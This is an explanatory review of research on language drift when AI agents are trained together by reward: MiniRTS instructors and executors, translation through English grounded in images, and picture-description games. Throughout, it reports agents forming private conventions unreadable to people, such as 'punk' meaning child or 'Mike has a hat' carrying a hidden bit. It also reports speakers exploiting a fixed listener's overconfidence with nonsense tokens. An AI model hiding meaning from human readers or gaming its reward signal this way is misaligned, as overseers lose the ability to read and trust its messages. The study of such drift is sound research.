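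The instructor network of Jacob and colleagues picks each instruction from the 500 that people used most often, so its grammar can't decay and any drift has to be in meaning. The executor reads the instruction and the state of the game and chooses an action for every unit. Both networks first learned by imitating the human players, then trained together against scripted opponents, earning 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw.

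For the multitask version, the researchers wrote new rule sets that assign the same five sets of attack strengths to different soldiers. In one, swordmen get the dragon's strengths, so they can attack dragons, which they can't do under the original rules. The best strategy differs between rule sets, but "build swordman" means the same in all of them. Each rule set has its own instructor, and all the instructors share one executor. The instructors all start as copies of the imitation-trained one, which matches the proof's equal-start condition.

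The win rates below are for the original rules. The last column shows how each executor did when paired with the instructor that had only imitated people, instead of its training partner. That instructor had never adapted to a reward-trained executor, so its instructions should keep their human meanings.

| Training of the executor | Games in training | Win rate with its own instructor | Win rate with the imitation-only instructor |
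|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Original rules | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Three rule sets | 45,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Original rules, longer training | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three rule sets, longer training | 135,000 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Reward training on the original rules alone more than doubled the win rate. It also made the executor more useful to the instructor trained only by imitation, so most of what the executor learned was still compatible with ordinary English. The executor trained on three rule sets did better with both instructors.

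Jacob and colleagues gave each rule set the same number of games, so the multitask executor played three times as many in total, which accounts for much of its advantage. With 45,000 games each, the single-task executor won 59.2% with the imitation-only instructor and the multitask executor won 60.7%, narrowing the gap from 12.3 points to 1.5. With its own instructor, the single-task executor was ahead by more than ten points, so multitask training has a real disadvantage for a developer who cares about only one set of rules and can run only a fixed number of games.

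The researchers also tested both executors on three new rule sets, using instructors trained for those rules. The multitask executor won 88.3%, 72.9% and 87.3% of games, compared with 74.8%, 57.5% and 73.2% for the single-task executor. With total games matched, its lead again shrank to between 2.4 and 4.2 points. The executors depended on their instructors' instructions. On one of the new rule sets, the multitask executor won only 33.2% of games with an instructor that chose at random, compared with 88.3% with the trained one.

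Even the smaller gaps could have causes other than word meaning. An executor trained under three rule sets has seen more varied combat, which probably helps under new rules. The imitation-only instructor also plans poorly, so part of the drop from one column of the table to the other comes from bad plans rather than misunderstandings.

### Why "swordman" shifted towards spearman

In a more direct test, the researchers sampled instructions that named a unit, such as "build spearman", and recorded which unit the executor trained. For each unit name, they calculated the share of each kind of unit trained, then added up the shares of the wrong units across all the names. This total, called the off-diagonal mass, was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask executor. The maximum would be 6, because there are six units (five kinds of soldier and the peasants who gather resources)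 and each name can contribute at most 1.

This is the best evidence that multitask training preserved meanings, because it doesn't depend on who wins. But a total of 1.98 is still a lot of wrong units. Some of them may not reflect drift, since the imitation-trained executor presumably made mistakes too. The paper gives no total for that executor, so it's unclear how much of the error came from reward training.

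The word "swordman" shifted the most, towards spearman. Jacob and colleagues explain that spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules. If the executor is told to build a swordman and builds a spearman by mistake, it wins a little more often, and training reinforces the mistake. The attack strengths add up to the same total for both units, so the advantage must come from something else, such as the units' other properties or the opponents they tend to meet.

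This differs from the reversal in the two-button game, where English and the reversed code earn the same reward and the agents' starting habits determine which one they adopt. In MiniRTS, misreading "swordman" earns more reward than reading it correctly, at least while the instructor keeps asking for swordmen. A better instructor would ask for spearmen, and the executor could then keep reading "swordman" correctly. The proof about equal instructors doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that reading a message correctly never earns less than misreading it.

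Multitask training can still help, for a different reason. Under one of the two added rule sets, swordmen can attack dragons and spearmen can't. An executor that confuses the two would lose games against an opponent that builds dragons, so the mistake no longer helps under every rule set. This explanation is plausible given the rules, but the researchers don't report which rule set made the difference.

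### Several partners instead of several tasks

The multitask executor had three instructors and three rule sets, and the researchers didn't test three instructors under the same rules, so the additional instructors may have contributed to the result. In the two-button game, identical copies of an instructor wouldn't help without a conflicting task. Real networks that start as copies may behave differently, because they train on different examples and draw different words by chance. Sullivan and Koller found that reasoning models trained separately from one base model drift in different ways.

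Agarwal and colleagues tried this with the picture dialogues of Das and colleagues. They trained either one questioner with three answerers or three questioners with one answerer, all starting from the same imitation-trained weights. For each batch of pictures, they picked one of the three at random to hold the conversation. Afterwards, 61 people ranked the dialogues of four systems on 102 pictures, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

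| Average rank | Imitation only | One pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

The single pair came last by a wide margin, while the agents with several partners did about as well as those that had only imitated people. The results followed the same pattern in an automatic test, where each answerer ranked 100 possible answers to a question. The answer a person had given ranked, on average, 5.3 after imitation alone, 7.1 for the single pair, and 5.5 and 5.6 with several partners.

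Having different partners seems to matter in itself, apart from the fact that each of the three interchangeable agents received only a third of the training and so had less time to drift. The lone questioner with three answerers had as many updates as the questioner in the single pair, and its questions still ranked far higher. The same is true of the lone answerer with three questioners.

Das and colleagues' gradual reward schedule may be what kept their agents speaking English. Agarwal and colleagues used the same kind of schedule, and their single pair of agents still drifted. The two studies used different network designs, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gradual schedule is clearly not enough in every case.

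Which agents talk to each other also matters. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studied a game with two situations and two actions. The agents invent their signals from scratch and take turns as sender and receiver. They never see each other's situations or actions and don't know which action is right for which situation. In 1,000 runs, pairs of agents learned to earn the full reward, but in about 40% of the runs the two always used the signals in opposite ways.

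For example, suppose the right response to a red light is to open a switch and the right response to a green light is to close it. Agent A sends "ba" for red, and agent B opens the switch when it receives "ba". Agent B sends "ba" for green, and agent A closes the switch when it receives "ba". Every exchange succeeds, although "ba" stands for red when A sends it and for green when B does.

A third agent that talks to both would expose the conflict, because it would have to open the switch when A sends "ba" and close it when B does. When three agents trained together from the start and all interacted, the sender's interpretation matched the receiver's action 98% of the time. They also coped with a newcomer, earning an average reward of 0.99 out of 1. When a third agent joined a pair that had already trained alone, the average was only 0.80, because pairs with opposite meanings could not adapt.

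Even with three agents, two that never talked to each other during training could both use signals one way while their common partner used them the opposite way. Once the researchers let all three interact, the average reward was 0.71. A similar experiment with four agents in two groups ended at 0.68.

These agents did not start with English, and they agreed only with one another. A whole community can still share a code that outsiders don't understand. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, argue that this happens in a fixed population. Its members start out different, but with enough training they adapt to one another and settle on the same private conventions.

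Their alternative is a population that keeps growing. They store earlier versions of the speakers and listeners and train a new listener to adapt quickly to any stored speaker. They then train the latest speaker with this listener, retrain that speaker on human captions and add it to the store. They do the same with the roles exchanged, and repeat the cycle to keep adding partners that behave somewhat differently from the existing ones.

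In a picture game with 5,000 human captions, speakers from the growing population scored 29.3 BLEU, compared with 24.2 for speakers that had learned only from captions. Speakers trained with a fixed population scored 25.4, slightly below the 26.1 scored by a single pair that alternated between the game and the captions. The growing population also did best in games with people, including 1,000 in which a person was the listener.

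Gupta and colleagues then paired speakers and listeners from five separate training runs. Agents from the growing population did almost as well with partners from other runs as with their own, while agents from fixed populations did much worse with partners from other runs. But the vocabulary had only 100 words, and every version also learned from human captions, so these results don't show that a population could preserve English without human data.

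Another approach trains many pairs separately and combines them afterwards. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, trained 50 agents that differed only in their random starting weights and found that they did slightly better with their own partners than with others. The researchers then trained a single student to imitate the predictions of a whole population, which improved performance in the picture game. Imitating the population should largely average out habits that only one pair has, but not those that all the pairs share.

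Studies of invented codes also suggest that differences between partners matter more than their number. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) reports that adding identical agents didn't make the code more regular or more stable across runs, and made the agents slightly worse at describing new objects. The results changed when the agents learned at different speeds. A later review, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), describes the evidence on population size as mixed and notes that varied learning rates restore only part of the expected benefit. Changing the ties between senders and receivers also helped. These studies measure the structure of invented codes, so they provide little direct evidence about whether English words keep their meanings.

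### Mixed partners for language models

Pretrained language models can also settle on private signals, and researchers have used a frozen partner to discourage this. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learns to play *Among Us*, in which crewmates discuss what they have seen and vote to eject a hidden imposter. If all the crewmates learned together, they could adopt a password, such as an odd phrase at the start of every message, and eject whoever left it out. The researchers therefore always kept one crewmate frozen. That crewmate would never learn the password, so the others would eject an innocent player if they relied on it.

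The trained crewmates produced coherent messages and won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. But the researchers also rewarded messages that helped others identify the imposter and penalised departures from the original model's language. The win rates therefore don't show how much the frozen crewmate contributed.

A population of only language models may also be a poor substitute for people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play a communication game with pictures. Any adaptation happened within the conversation, without further training. Pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and consistent while using shorter messages, but pairs of one person and one model did not. When the researchers prompted the models to imitate the way people talk, message length in the mixed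 pairs matched that of human pairs, but the partners still shared fewer words and made more mistakes than two people or two models did.

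## Translating from French to German through English: grounding words in images

Adding partners protects English only if some of them keep using words with their human meanings. Lee and colleagues used images as a check from outside the conversation. Every sentence in their game describes a photograph, so a separate network can test whether an agent's English still matches the photograph. Researchers call this grounding, which means tying words to something other than text.

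### English as the middle step

The first agent translates a French sentence into English, and the second translates that English into German. Only the German counts. The second agent learns to give the human German translation a high probability after reading the English message. The first agent learns by REINFORCE, with the reward

R = log p_B(German | English message),

where p_B is the probability that the second agent assigns to the human German translation. Because the second agent keeps learning too, it can adjust to whatever the first one writes.

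Both agents had first learned translation from TED talks. For joint training, the researchers switched to Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 photographs with captions in English, French and German. The agents trained on the French and German captions, and the researchers used the English ones only for scoring.

The game suits the study of drift because every English message has a human reference with the same intended meaning, unlike a message in a negotiation. BLEU against the English captions measures language quality, and BLEU against the German captions measures task performance. Even the pretrained agent scores only 27.18 out of 100 in English, so changes in the score matter more than its level. Lu and colleagues later used the same game to test a remedy that needs no pictures, as did *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*.

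Before joint training, the pair scored 27.18 for English and 16.30 for German. Training on the reward alone raised German to 24.51 and cut English to 12.38. Most of the improvement in German didn't depend on the drift. When the researchers froze the first agent and trained only the second, English stayed at 27.18 and German still rose to 22.37. Training the first agent as well added about two points for German and lowered English by about 15.

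### Repeated tables and a child called "punk"

One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. After training on the reward alone, the first agent translated it as "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. The second agent decides independently where the German sentence ends, so the first gets no reward for ending its English message and tends to fill the rest of the allowed length by repeating a word.

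The English message is no longer grammatical and no longer contains the word "man". The second agent still produces a German sentence meaning that an older man in a black shirt is looking at the table. It apparently interprets "teaching" as "man", though it changes the jacket to a shirt.

The clearest case of a changed meaning is "punk". In one training run, the first agent wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" for a caption about a child sitting on a rock. The second agent's German, which means "a child sits on a rock", matched the human translation word for word, so this sentence would get a perfect task score. The first agent used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contains "child". Lee and colleagues found no training text that connects the two words, so the agents must have made the connection during joint training. The first agent may have produced "punk"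 by chance, since its training also encourages varied word choice, and the second agent may have learned to read it as "child" before further training could eliminate the word.

The private code was not very reliable. In another "punk" example, the human caption describes a toddler eating a snack at a table, but the German translation describes a child reading a book at a table.

### Rewarding fluency and fit to the picture

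The researchers tried two additions to the first agent's reward. One is the log-likelihood of the message under a language model trained on human text:

R_LM = log p_B(German | message) + β_LM log p_LM(message).

The other uses an image-retrieval network, which had learned from human captions to match sentences with photographs:

R_G = log p_B(German | message) + β_G log p_G(photograph | message).

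The second term is high when the message fits the right photograph better than it fits others. The weights β_LM and β_G set how much each added term counts. The agents never see the photographs, and the two scoring networks stay fixed during the game, so unlike the second agent, they can't adapt to a private code.

The scores below are averages over three runs. Each language model was trained on Wikipedia articles (WikiText103), the captions of one of two photo collections, or all three sources together.

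| Language model in the reward | English BLEU without / with image term | German BLEU without / with image term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 / 14.20 | 24.51 / 26.23 |
| Wikipedia | 21.63 / 23.65 | 26.88 / 27.87 |
| COCO captions | 25.05 / 26.24 | 27.66 / 27.86 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 / 25.99 | 27.60 / 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 / 24.75 | 27.67 / 28.08 |

With both terms and a language model trained on COCO captions, the English score ended within a point of where it started. German scored more than three points higher than with the plain reward. For comparison, a network that translated directly from French to German scored 30.73.

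Restricting the agents to English made them better at the task, even though the task doesn't reward English. The relabelling argument implies that many other codes could do as well, but training may not find one of them, because the number of possible messages is vast and the second agent already knows how to translate English. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added terms narrow the search to a smaller and more stable set of messages. In this game, then, drift was more a sign that the agents had settled on a mediocre code than a side effect of success.

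### Which words the agents overused and dropped

The plain reward flattened the distribution of word frequencies. The first agent used the most common English words much less than people do, perhaps because words like "to" do little to distinguish one caption from another. It used more different tokens across all the captions than before joint training (3,197 compared with 2,867), but fewer within each sentence.

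The language-model term had the opposite effect. Using common words is a safe way to raise likelihood, so the agent overused them, and its vocabulary shrank to 2,438 tokens. Adding the image term brought the agent's word frequencies closest to those of the pretrained agent.

The researchers also ran the agents on TED talks, which the agents had last seen during pretraining. The table shows the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the same message, calculated from the paper's counts.

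| Source of the English | Captions | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9% | 14% |
| Agent before joint training | 13% | 15% |
| Plain reward | 35% | 44% |
| With language-model term | 22% | 39% |
| With both terms | 16% | 26% |

Together, the two terms removed almost all of the repetition on captions but left a lot of it on talks. An agent can therefore show little repetition on the kind of text it trained on and still write poor English elsewhere.

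Another count on the talks measured how often the agent produced a word of a given type when the human reference contained it. With the plain reward, it produced "to" 22% of the time and the full stop 36%. Adding the language-model term raised these figures to 55% and 84%, but barely changed those for nouns and verbs and lowered adjectives from 32% to 21%. Adding the image term as well brought adjectives back to 33% and raised verbs from 18% to 26% and nouns from 39% to 43%. It seems that the language-model term restores grammar and the image term restores some of the content.

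### How much the pictures contributed

Lee and colleagues conclude that fluency and grounding work best together, and their scores support that. The scores give less support to the emphasis on images in the paper's title, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. After the English score had fallen by nearly 15 points, the image term without a language model raised it by less than two. The language-model term raised it by between 9 and 13. A language model trained on COCO captions, with no images in the reward, scored 25.05, compared with 23.65 for the image term combined with the Wikipedia model.

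The effect of the images is small but probably real, since it was positive in all five comparisons, ranging from 1.1 to 2.0 points. The researchers also report that the English differed significantly in each case, but that test compares one run of each version, and scores varied between runs by about as much as the effect.

The comparison with the Wikipedia model also overstates the benefit of images. The retrieval network learned from the captions of Flickr30k, the collection that Multi30k extends, so adding it to the reward brought in human English about similar scenes, text that the Wikipedia model lacked. When the language model had also learned from Flickr30k captions, the image term added 1.1 points instead of 2.0. The retrieval network can penalize "punk" only because people had used the word "child" in captions for pictures of children.

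The image term could prevent every word swap like "punk" and still barely change the BLEU score, since a single wrong noun lowers BLEU only slightly. Lee and colleagues saw a few such swaps in agents trained with the language-model term alone and none in agents trained with both terms. But they looked at examples and didn't count swaps across the vocabulary, and "punk" appeared in only one model. Counting how often each common noun keeps its meaning, with and without the image term, would be a better test of the image term than BLEU.

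### Later experiments with image rewards

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) later trained a captioning network whose only reward was how well its captions matched the image. The reward came from CLIP, a much larger model that scores the match between a text and an image. A retrieval model ranked the right image first for 42.5% of the new captions, compared with 29.5% of human captions. But BLEU fell from 32.5 to 6.2, and one caption about parked planes ended with "motion position area motionn".

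No partner was learning here, so co-adaptation can't explain the drift. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, point to the scoring model, which largely ignores word order and so barely penalizes bad grammar. Both teams repaired the reward by training on examples of bad captions. Cho and colleagues added a grammar score, learned from human captions with words shuffled, repeated or removed, and BLEU recovered to 16.9. Moratelli and colleagues retrained CLIP to reject the faulty captions that CLIP rewards had produced. In one of their set-ups, this cut repeated words per caption from 11.8 to 2.7, compared with 1.5 before any reward training.

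An image reward doesn't always damage the language. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) rewarded a captioner when a frozen copy of CLIP could pick the right picture out of 100 from its caption. On COCO, BLEU barely changed, from 32.60 to 32.31, while correct retrieval rose from 74.2% to 84.8%. The difference from Cho and colleagues' result may be due to the reward, which compared pictures instead of scoring one at a time, or to the very small training steps.

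On a second collection, whose captions come from text attached to web images, BLEU fell from 7.32 to 3.92, so by that measure the captioner had drifted. But people picked the right picture from ten similar ones 47.6% of the time with the new captions, compared with 36.2% with the captions from before reward training and 42.8% with the human ones. A lower BLEU score is a problem only if the reference captions are good, and the web captions were often vague out of context ("digital art selected for the #"), so moving away from them made the language more useful to people.

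These captioners had no partner that learned with them. *Dialog without Dialog Data* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tests more directly whether pictures prevent drift in conversation. A questioner has to find a secret picture in a small pool by questioning a frozen network that can see it. The questioner first learned to ask questions from human examples, then trained on the game.

The English drifted even though the pictures were part of the task. With nine everyday photographs and nine questions, ordinary training raised the success rate from 18% to 78%, but it also raised the perplexity of the questions from 2.7 to 40.7. When the nine pictures were all of animals or all of birds, perplexity also rose several-fold, and the success rate barely changed. Cogswell and colleagues note that the answering network often made mistakes and suggest that the questioner could learn to exploit answers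 that made no sense to people.

Their remedy separates what to ask from how to say it. A planner picks a combination of discrete symbols, and a speaker turns the symbols into a question. Training on the game changes only the planner. Perplexity then stayed at about its original level in all six versions of the game. The success rate was higher than with ordinary training in every version except the one with nine everyday photographs, where it reached only 53%. When people answered the questions, the new questioner found the picture 69% of the time, compared with 45% for the drifted one and 23% for the one that had never trained on the game.

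The researchers' further tests suggest that their way of pretraining the symbols did more to protect the language than freezing the speaker did. The pretraining pushed each symbol to carry as little information as possible beyond what the question needed. Whether the protection came from pretraining or freezing, it did not come from the pictures.

Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, again used picture games to train translation, this time with a large pretrained multilingual model. They expected drift even with images and added a KL penalty to limit it, so their results can't show the effect of grounding alone. Describing pictures to a partner improved later translation for Chinese, but for Sinhala BLEU fell from 2.95 to 0.04. When the sender instead translated human captions and the receiver picked the matching picture, translation improved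 in all four languages tested. The researchers suspect that the model's internal representations of images and text didn't match, which is a different problem from drift.

### Words that no picture shows

Every sentence that Lee and colleagues used in joint training describes something that can be photographed. Some words are harder to picture than others. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a continuum from concrete words such as "ball" to abstract ones such as "utopia", which people often define through other words. If two agents swapped the words "justice" and "freedom", an image-retrieval network would have little basis for scoring one above the other.

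An image reward may also discourage a model from using abstract words at all. Dessì and colleagues compared the adjectives most typical of each kind of caption. The list for human captions began with "new", "other" and "musical", while the list for captions produced after reward training began with "red", "green" and "blue". The captioner had replaced abstract adjectives with words that help pick out a picture, rather than giving them new meanings. This suits a picture game, but losing abstract words would be a serious problem for an agent that has to discuss contracts.

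Research on how networks learn words, rather than lose them, points to similar limits. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small language models on captions with and without the images. The images helped the models judge which words are related, but almost only when text was scarce. With 50 million tokens of captions, the text-only models did as well or better. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) found that grounding improved concrete words more than abstract ones, and cites earlier evidence that still pictures help little with verbs because they show little of an action. The rise in verbs that Lee and colleagues saw on TED talks doesn't fully fit these findings, though keeping a verb that an agent already knows may be easier than learning it from pictures.

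Abstract words might still benefit indirectly from images. In *Language with Vision* (2022), researchers learned a mapping from text to images using concrete words, then applied it to all words, and the representations of abstract words improved too. They suggest that abstract words depend on concrete ones, so representing concrete words more accurately also improves the rest. *How direct is the link between words and images?* (2022) supports the same idea. However, too much visual information made the representations of abstract words worse. If the explanation applies to drift, keeping the meanings of words like "child" and "table" stable would also help stabilize the meanings of abstract words. The lower repetition on TED talks with the image term is compatible with this, but repetition does not measure meaning, and none of these studies tested whether abstract words keep their meanings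 under reward training.

Language itself might also anchor word meanings. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that people can acquire concepts from language alone as well as through the senses. One possible language-based check comes from *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), which moves the picture game into text because most captions are short and concrete. Instead of an image, the speaker must convey a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be if what it wants to say is true. "The court overturned the ruling" rules out some worlds and leaves others, though no photograph could confirm it. The researchers designed the game to expose models to abstract concepts and complex sentences, not to prevent drift. To prevent drift, it would need a listener that keeps the meanings it learned from human text,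 because two agents that learn together can swap the meanings of "overturned" and "upheld" as easily as those of "cup" and "key".

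## Describing a picture to a partner: when fluent and true sentences carry a private meaning

An image-retrieval network can filter out sentences that don't fit the picture, but not sentences that fit it and also tell the partner something no person would read in them. Lazaridou and colleagues, who named this problem pragmatic drift, tested whether it can arise without bad grammar or false descriptions. They let the speaker send only sentences that people had written about the target picture, and a private convention still seems to have formed.

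### A game with two similar pictures

The game uses 10,000 clip-art scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, with about six human captions for each scene. The speaker and the listener see the same two scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a sentence, the listener picks a scene, and both agents get a reward of 1 for a right choice or −1 for a wrong one. The results below are for 1,000 difficult pairs in which the two scenes look alike.

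The speaker learns its English from captions that each describe a single scene, so it learns to say what is true of a scene but not what sets that scene apart from another. The reward is supposed to teach it to describe those differences. In a short trial with people in both roles, listeners' accuracy rose from 81% with a random caption of the target to 97% with a caption picked by someone who could see both scenes.

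The researchers trained speakers with two kinds of artificial listener. A joint listener learned together with the speaker, while a fixed listener learned beforehand from human captions and then stayed the same. For each pair of scenes, the fixed listener trained on the target caption that shared the fewest words with the other scene's captions. After training, people took over the listener's role and made 400 choices for each speaker.

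### Adding the reward to a captioner

Most of the speakers start from a captioner, a network that has learned to imitate the human captions and sees only the target. The researchers combined the captioner with the reward in three ways.

Fine-tuning continues to train the captioner with REINFORCE, using the listener's choice as the reward. One version adds a penalty for KL divergence from the original captioner. The captioner still sees only the target, because it has no input for a second scene.

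Multi-task training works on both goals at once by minimising

L = L_task + λ L_caption,

where L_task is the REINFORCE loss for the game and L_caption is the cross-entropy on human captions. The researchers tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

Reranking leaves the captioner frozen. The captioner draws 20 candidate sentences for the target, and a separate network, the reranker, looks at both scenes and picks one of the 20. The reward trains only the reranker. In a version called the product of experts, the reranker chooses sentence *s* with a probability proportional to

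q(*s* | target, other scene) × p(*s* | target)^λ,

where p is the captioner's own probability for the sentence and q is a score that the reranker learns. With λ = 0, the captioner has no further influence once it has supplied the candidates. With λ = 1, the sentences it finds likely have an advantage.

The other version, the noisy channel, uses

r(target | *s*, both scenes) × p(*s* | target),

where r is the reranker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading *s*. Suppose the captioner gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny is holding a ball" a probability of 0.4. If both scenes show Mike in a hat, r is 0.5 for the hat sentence. If the ball appears almost only in the target, r might be 0.9 for the ball sentence. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so the speaker mentions the ball.

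For comparison, the researchers also trained a speaker from random weights with 100 arbitrary symbols and no English.

| Speaker | Success with its joint listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Code learned from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Captioner without reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 82% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 94% | 71% |
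| Multi-task, λ = 1 | 90% | 69% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92% | 81% |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91% | 78% |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 86% |

The agents did best with the invented code, but people could only guess. More surprisingly, all four speakers in which the reward changed the captioner itself did worse with people than the captioner with no reward training.

Fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised the speaker's score by two points with its own listener but lowered it by nine points with people. With 400 choices per speaker, nine points is about three times the standard error, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison isn't perfect, because people judged the fine-tuned and multi-task speakers in one session and the captioner and rerankers in another. Annotators who read many garbled messages may have become less careful.

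The fine-tuned speaker also never saw the other scene, so it couldn't learn what the reward was meant to teach, which was to mention whatever differed in a particular pair. It could only learn habits that helped on average, and some of those evidently helped only its own listener.

The penalty did improve the language scores. Without it, fine-tuning produced messages like "it is camping camping", with many more repetitions and an average log-probability of −442 under a language model. With the penalty, the average was −11.8, close to the captioner's −8.6. But more ordinary English didn't always help people. In multi-task training, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 improved the log-probability from −18.1 to −10.7, while success with people fell from 71% to 69%. In the product of experts, raising λ from 0 to 1 also improved the language scores, while success with people fell from 81% to 78%. Both drops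 are small enough to be noise, but neither result shows an improvement.

Only the noisy channel was clearly better for people than the plain captioner. It may do better than the product of experts because it has to compare each sentence with each scene separately, which may leave less room for arbitrary associations. The product of experts merges the two scenes into a single vector and scores each sentence against it, using word representations learned from the reward alone. The noisy channel also learns its word representations from the reward. One of the product of experts' messages was "the tent is in the tree", apparently with "tree" standing for the ground. So a reranker can produce semantic drift even with a frozen captioner, by favouring the captioner's mistakes.

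### Choosing only among human captions

Most of these speakers sent some sentences that were ungrammatical or false, so the table can't show whether pragmatic drift occurs by itself. To find out, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the captioner's 20 samples with the target's human captions, so that the product of experts could choose only among fluent and accurate sentences. They then varied how much of the system the reward could change. They trained the joint listener's language network in every version, and froze the image networks, which turn the scenes into vectors, in only one.

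| What learned from the reward, besides the listener's language network | Success with joint listener | Success with people | Agents' lead over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 points |
| Reranker and both image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 points |

As more parts of the system learned together, the agents understood each other better but people understood the speaker less well, even though the speaker used only sentences that people had written about the target picture.

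In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the joint listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to attach extra meaning to the sentence. It might have meant that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the target was the darker of the two images. They compare this to how people agree on wording in conversation.

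A speaker that can't change any sentence can still send a private message by choosing which one to say. Suppose "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny is smiling" are both true of both scenes. The speaker could use the hat sentence when the target is the darker scene and the smiling sentence when it is the lighter one. Neither sentence helps a person tell the scenes apart, but the choice between them gives the listener one bit of information, enough to pick one scene out of two.

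None of the automatic measures in the paper can detect such a convention. The sentence has a normal log-probability under a language model because a person wrote it, and a normal log-probability given the target because it describes the target. Its overlap with human captions is perfect. All of these measures ignore the other scene. Lazaridou and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the measures easy to use for other tasks.

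A measure that included the other scene would show that "Mike has a hat" fits both equally well. This would establish only that the sentence is ambiguous, and a captioner that uses no private meanings also writes ambiguous sentences. The evidence for a private meaning is that the listener keeps choosing the correct scene when the sentences are ambiguous to people. Finding that evidence requires a human listener, or at least one that reads as people do.

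The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If people again made 400 choices per version, their decline from 92% to 88% is only about twice the standard error. Most of the change in the lead comes from the agents' gain of eight points, and some of that gain may reflect better vision rather than a private convention. The image networks had learned from photographs, so training them on clip art could have improved their ability to recognise a yellow hat. That wouldn't explain why people did worse, though. The fixed listener could help to separate the two explanations, since its image network had been trained on these scenes but it couldn't have developed a convention with the speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues don't report how it did on these messages.

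A pair may also have drifted even if its listener only matches people's accuracy, because people are better than the network at interpreting captions. With random human captions, which rule out a convention on the speaker's side, joint listeners chose correctly 74% of the time and people 81%. A pair with no pragmatic drift should therefore score several points below people.

Still, the reward helped people on balance. People understood 88% of the messages from even the most drifted of the three speakers, compared with 81% for captions chosen at random. The private convention offset some of the benefit of learning to choose a caption.

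### Training with a listener that doesn't change

Like the frozen partner in the 2017 negotiations, the fixed listener can't learn a private code with the speaker. It was also a fairly good stand-in for people. For most of the speakers in the main experiment, its success rate was within a few points of the human rate. The largest gap was for the speaker fine-tuned with the KL penalty, where the fixed listener chose correctly 77% of the time and people 69%. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of the speakers using rewards from the fixed listener.

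| Speaker | Success with the fixed listener it trained with | Success with people | Success with people after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 80% | 68% | 71% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 93% | 86% | 81% |
| Noisy channel | 88% | 87% | 86% |

The fixed listener helped two of the four speakers. It made little difference to the noisy channel speaker, which had the least to gain, and didn't help the multi-task speaker. People still did no better with the speaker fine-tuned with the KL penalty (75%) than with the captioner that had no reward training (78%). Three of the four speakers still did at least six points better with the artificial listener than with people.

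However, the speaker can still adapt to a fixed listener's faults. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021), speakers learned only from a fixed listener's choices in a game with three pictures of coloured shapes. When the speaker was limited to the 15 tokens found in human-readable descriptions of the shapes, it succeeded in 90% of new games with the listener it had trained with and 80% with a different one. When it could use all 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it succeeded in 94% of games with the training listener but 36% with a different one, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the tokens it sent in that case related to shapes and colours.

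Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the listener's overconfidence. The listener had never seen most of these tokens, but it made confident choices instead of treating its options as equally likely, and the speaker learned which nonsense led to which choice. Their remedy is to average the predictions of up to 30 listeners that learned separately. The listeners all understand the usual descriptions but disagree about nonsense, so the speaker can no longer rely on nonsense for reward. With more listeners, the gap between familiar and new listeners closed, and with 30 the share of relevant tokens rose to 48%.

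This may be why the fixed listener helped some of Lazaridou and colleagues' speakers more than others. The multi-task speaker with λ = 0.1 had a lot of freedom to learn strings that exploited the listener. The KL penalty and the frozen captioner both keep a speaker close to the kind of human sentences the listener was trained on.

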